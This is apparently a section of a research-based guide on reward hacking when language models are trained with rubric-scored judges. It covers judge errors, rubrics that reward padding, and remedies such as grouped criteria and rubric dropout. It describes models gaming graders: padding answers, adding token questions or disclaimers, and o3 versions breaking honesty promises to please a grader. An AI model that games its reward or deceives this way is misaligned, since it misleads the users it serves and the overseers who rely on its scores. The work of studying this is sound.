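A judge that makes occasional mistakes in an audit can do more damage in training, because the model produces many replies and learns from whichever ones score well, which is how reward hacking starts. Mahmoud and colleagues set out to separate two causes of reward hacking. The judge may misapply the rubric, or it may correctly apply an incomplete one.

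To study the judge's errors, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on medical and scientific prompts, each with its own rubric. Some runs used GPT-4o-mini as the judge, as Gunjal and colleagues had done, and others used the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then judged the same answers with the same rubrics. At each checkpoint, the researchers calculated how much of the credit that the training judge had newly given since the previous checkpoint was rejected by all three panel models.

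| | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel before training | 76–83% | 92% |
| New credit rejected by the panel, medicine | Rose from 39% to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| New credit rejected by the panel, science | Rose from 63% to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |
| HealthBench score | Peaked at 0.293, ended at 0.277 | Ended at 0.316 |

By the end of training with the weaker judge, most of the criteria the model was newly rewarded for meeting were ones the panel thought it hadn't met. Models with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same pattern in medicine. The panel can be wrong, but its members scored about 80 on macro-F1, a measure that balances accuracy on passes and fails, when their grades were compared with those of medical and scientific experts. Mahmoud and colleagues say this is within the range of agreement between human graders.

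The mistakes fell into three groups of similar size. The judge passed answers that met only part of a criterion, credited answers with things they hadn't stated, or accepted a related topic in place of the required claim. The judging prompt explicitly required answers to meet every part of a criterion. The stronger judge made the same kinds of mistake, but about one-seventh as many.

Fan and Yoon tested for such errors by taking 1,000 answers that had received credit, having GPT-5.5 remove everything that satisfied the criterion, and running the judges again. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of cases and GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%. In one example, the rubric required the model to ask where a patient lived, and the judge passed an answer that only said guidelines vary by region.

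One remedy is to have the judge give three scores for each criterion: whether the answer satisfies it, whether the required content is present, and whether the evidence supports it. The criterion then counts only as much as the lowest of the three. Removing these checks lowered results by 1.22 points on HealthBench-Hard and 2.59 points on the dental benchmark.

### When the rubric leaves something out

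A stronger judge solves only part of the problem. Mahmoud and colleagues asked the panel of three judges to compare the untrained model's answers with those of the medical model trained with GPT-OSS-120B. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it had the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it didn't.

On a scale from 1 to 7, the trained model's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness. They were almost three times as long. The researchers trace these changes to what the rubrics rewarded. Criteria met by including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a format, carried 90.2% of the weight, while those that penalize errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%. After training, the model satisfied 42.5% of the first kind, up from 27.6%, and slightly fewer of the second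 kind than before.

This imbalance probably affects many rubrics, because it is easier to list what a good answer should contain than every way it can go wrong. But the evidence that the imbalance is the cause is a correlation, and Mahmoud and colleagues had only one training run for each setting. The judges without a rubric also had a standard, since their prompt told them to count false claims and to prefer a short accurate answer to a longer one with several mistakes, which works against a model that has learned to write more.

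The choice of judge matters too. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* repeated the comparison in other subjects without a rubric. In medicine, two judges preferred the untrained model in 66% and 94% of pairs. In science, one judge preferred the untrained model in 1% of pairs and the other in 90%. In writing, both overwhelmingly preferred the trained model.

### Changing how the criteria add up

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* instead attributes the damage in medicine to the weighted sum, which lets a model make up for a missed decision by adding easy material. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics and measured its coverage and appropriateness on HealthBench. *Coverage* is the score on the criteria written for each conversation, which resemble those used in training. *Appropriateness* is the score on separate criteria that physicians had agreed on, such as stating an emergency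 referral clearly instead of burying it.

| Training reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Same criteria in groups that must hold together | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| Rewritten groups with failure clauses (ProRubric) | 35.0 | 36.8 |

Coverage, which would usually be the published score for such a model, improved. Appropriateness fell by more than half, with much of the drop in the first 50 of 300 training steps. When a user wrote "My baby has a fever", the model trained on the weighted sum replied with almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria. The model trained with ProRubric, the paper's own method, met both with a reply about half as long.

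Shorter answers barely helped, but grouping the criteria without changing their wording recovered about a third of the loss. This is good evidence that how the scores are combined matters as well as how the criteria are worded. Failure clauses, which void a group's credit, added only about two points. Even ProRubric recovered less than two-fifths of the loss and left the model well below where it had started. It still adds the group scores together, so extra material can still raise the total. A language model judged both measures, and no physicians graded the answers.

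One overall score worked about as well as ProRubric in medicine, but it doesn't show the separate verdicts. ProRubric is a compromise that gives one verdict for each of two to five groups.

In the same study, a model trained to imitate example answers from the medical dataset, without any rubric score, reached 66.3 for appropriateness, above the untrained model. But a larger model trained the same way on science examples lost 12 points on GPQA-Diamond. A company with good tutoring transcripts might still do well to train on those first and use the judge for what they don't cover.

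### Making the score harder to exploit

Other remedies leave the criteria as they are. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) removes a random part of each rubric at every training step, so that the model can't rely on the same easy criteria every time. The judge scores all replies to a prompt on the same remaining criteria, which keeps their scores comparable.

The training judge was GPT-4o-mini, and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, was used to check progress every 20 steps. In ordinary medical training, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score rose to 72%. Dropping about half the criteria raised the stronger judge's average score late in training from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine and from 50.4% to 57.4% in science. The science score still fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 points when no criteria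 were dropped.

This method would need an exception for a role's rubric. If a training step drops "leaves the final step to the student" from the tutor's four criteria, the hint and the worked solution tie at 4 points out of 6. With a longer rubric, a training step could drop every criterion that favours the hint, and the worked solution would win. The company should therefore keep the criteria for essential duties in the reward at every training step.

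Stopping training early is another option. In the experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues, the self-internalization gap was smallest within 100 steps of the best panel score, whereas the training judge's score was not a useful warning sign. Measuring the gap doesn't require a second judge, but it does require the company to have access to the trained model's probabilities.

Developers can also look for weaknesses before training begins. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs defects in the rubric at that stage. In *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trace over-optimization to errors at the top of the scoring range, so they build rubrics that distinguish excellent answers from very good ones. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) test a monitoring method by planting a known bias in the judge and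 looking for when the model begins to exploit it.

### What a tutor might learn instead of tutoring

These hacking experiments mostly used medical and scientific questions, so applying their results to a role's duties is an inference. The main risk seems to be a rubric that rewards visible signs of a duty, because a model can easily include them in a reply that violates the duty. A guiding question signals that a tutor is leaving the thinking to the student, and a disclaimer signals that a financial adviser knows the limits of the role. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that models can satisfy safety criteria by adding boilerplate disclaimers.

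Suppose that, early in training, the tutor nearly always gives a full solution. It writes four replies that all give away the answer, but one ends by asking, "What would you try first next time?" The judge counts this as a guiding question, which the criterion's wording allows. That reply scores 0.6 and the others score 0.4, so its advantage is about +1.7 and theirs is about −0.6. Training therefore strongly encourages the closing question, even though the reply gave away the answer like the rest.

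Once the tutor starts writing hints, the hints' score of 0.8 should beat the full solution's 0.6. But if the judge also mistakes the closing question for a step left to the student, the full solution passes all four criteria and scores 1.0. The tutor would then learn to solve the problem and add a question at the end. Similarly, an adviser could learn to say that it isn't giving personal advice and then recommend a particular fund.

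A rubric of mostly prohibitions would create the opposite incentive, and the tutor might learn to answer every message with "What do you think?" A separate usefulness score like HIPO's would penalize that habit.

The company can check for both habits by having teachers compare replies from before and after training without seeing the rubric. It should do this at several points during training, since quality in these experiments often peaked well before the end. Teachers can also delete a reply's closing question and check whether the rest leaves the student anything to do.

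A model may also learn to follow what it believes about its grader. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found that later versions of OpenAI's o3, from a training run without safety training, sided more with the grader than with users or developers when their preferences conflicted. A late version broke an explicit promise to be honest 87% of the time after learning that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% after learning that it rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. That run didn't train the model for a particular role, but a tutor with the same tendency might give hints only where it expected a grader to reward them. It could still do well on every test the company scored with its rubric.
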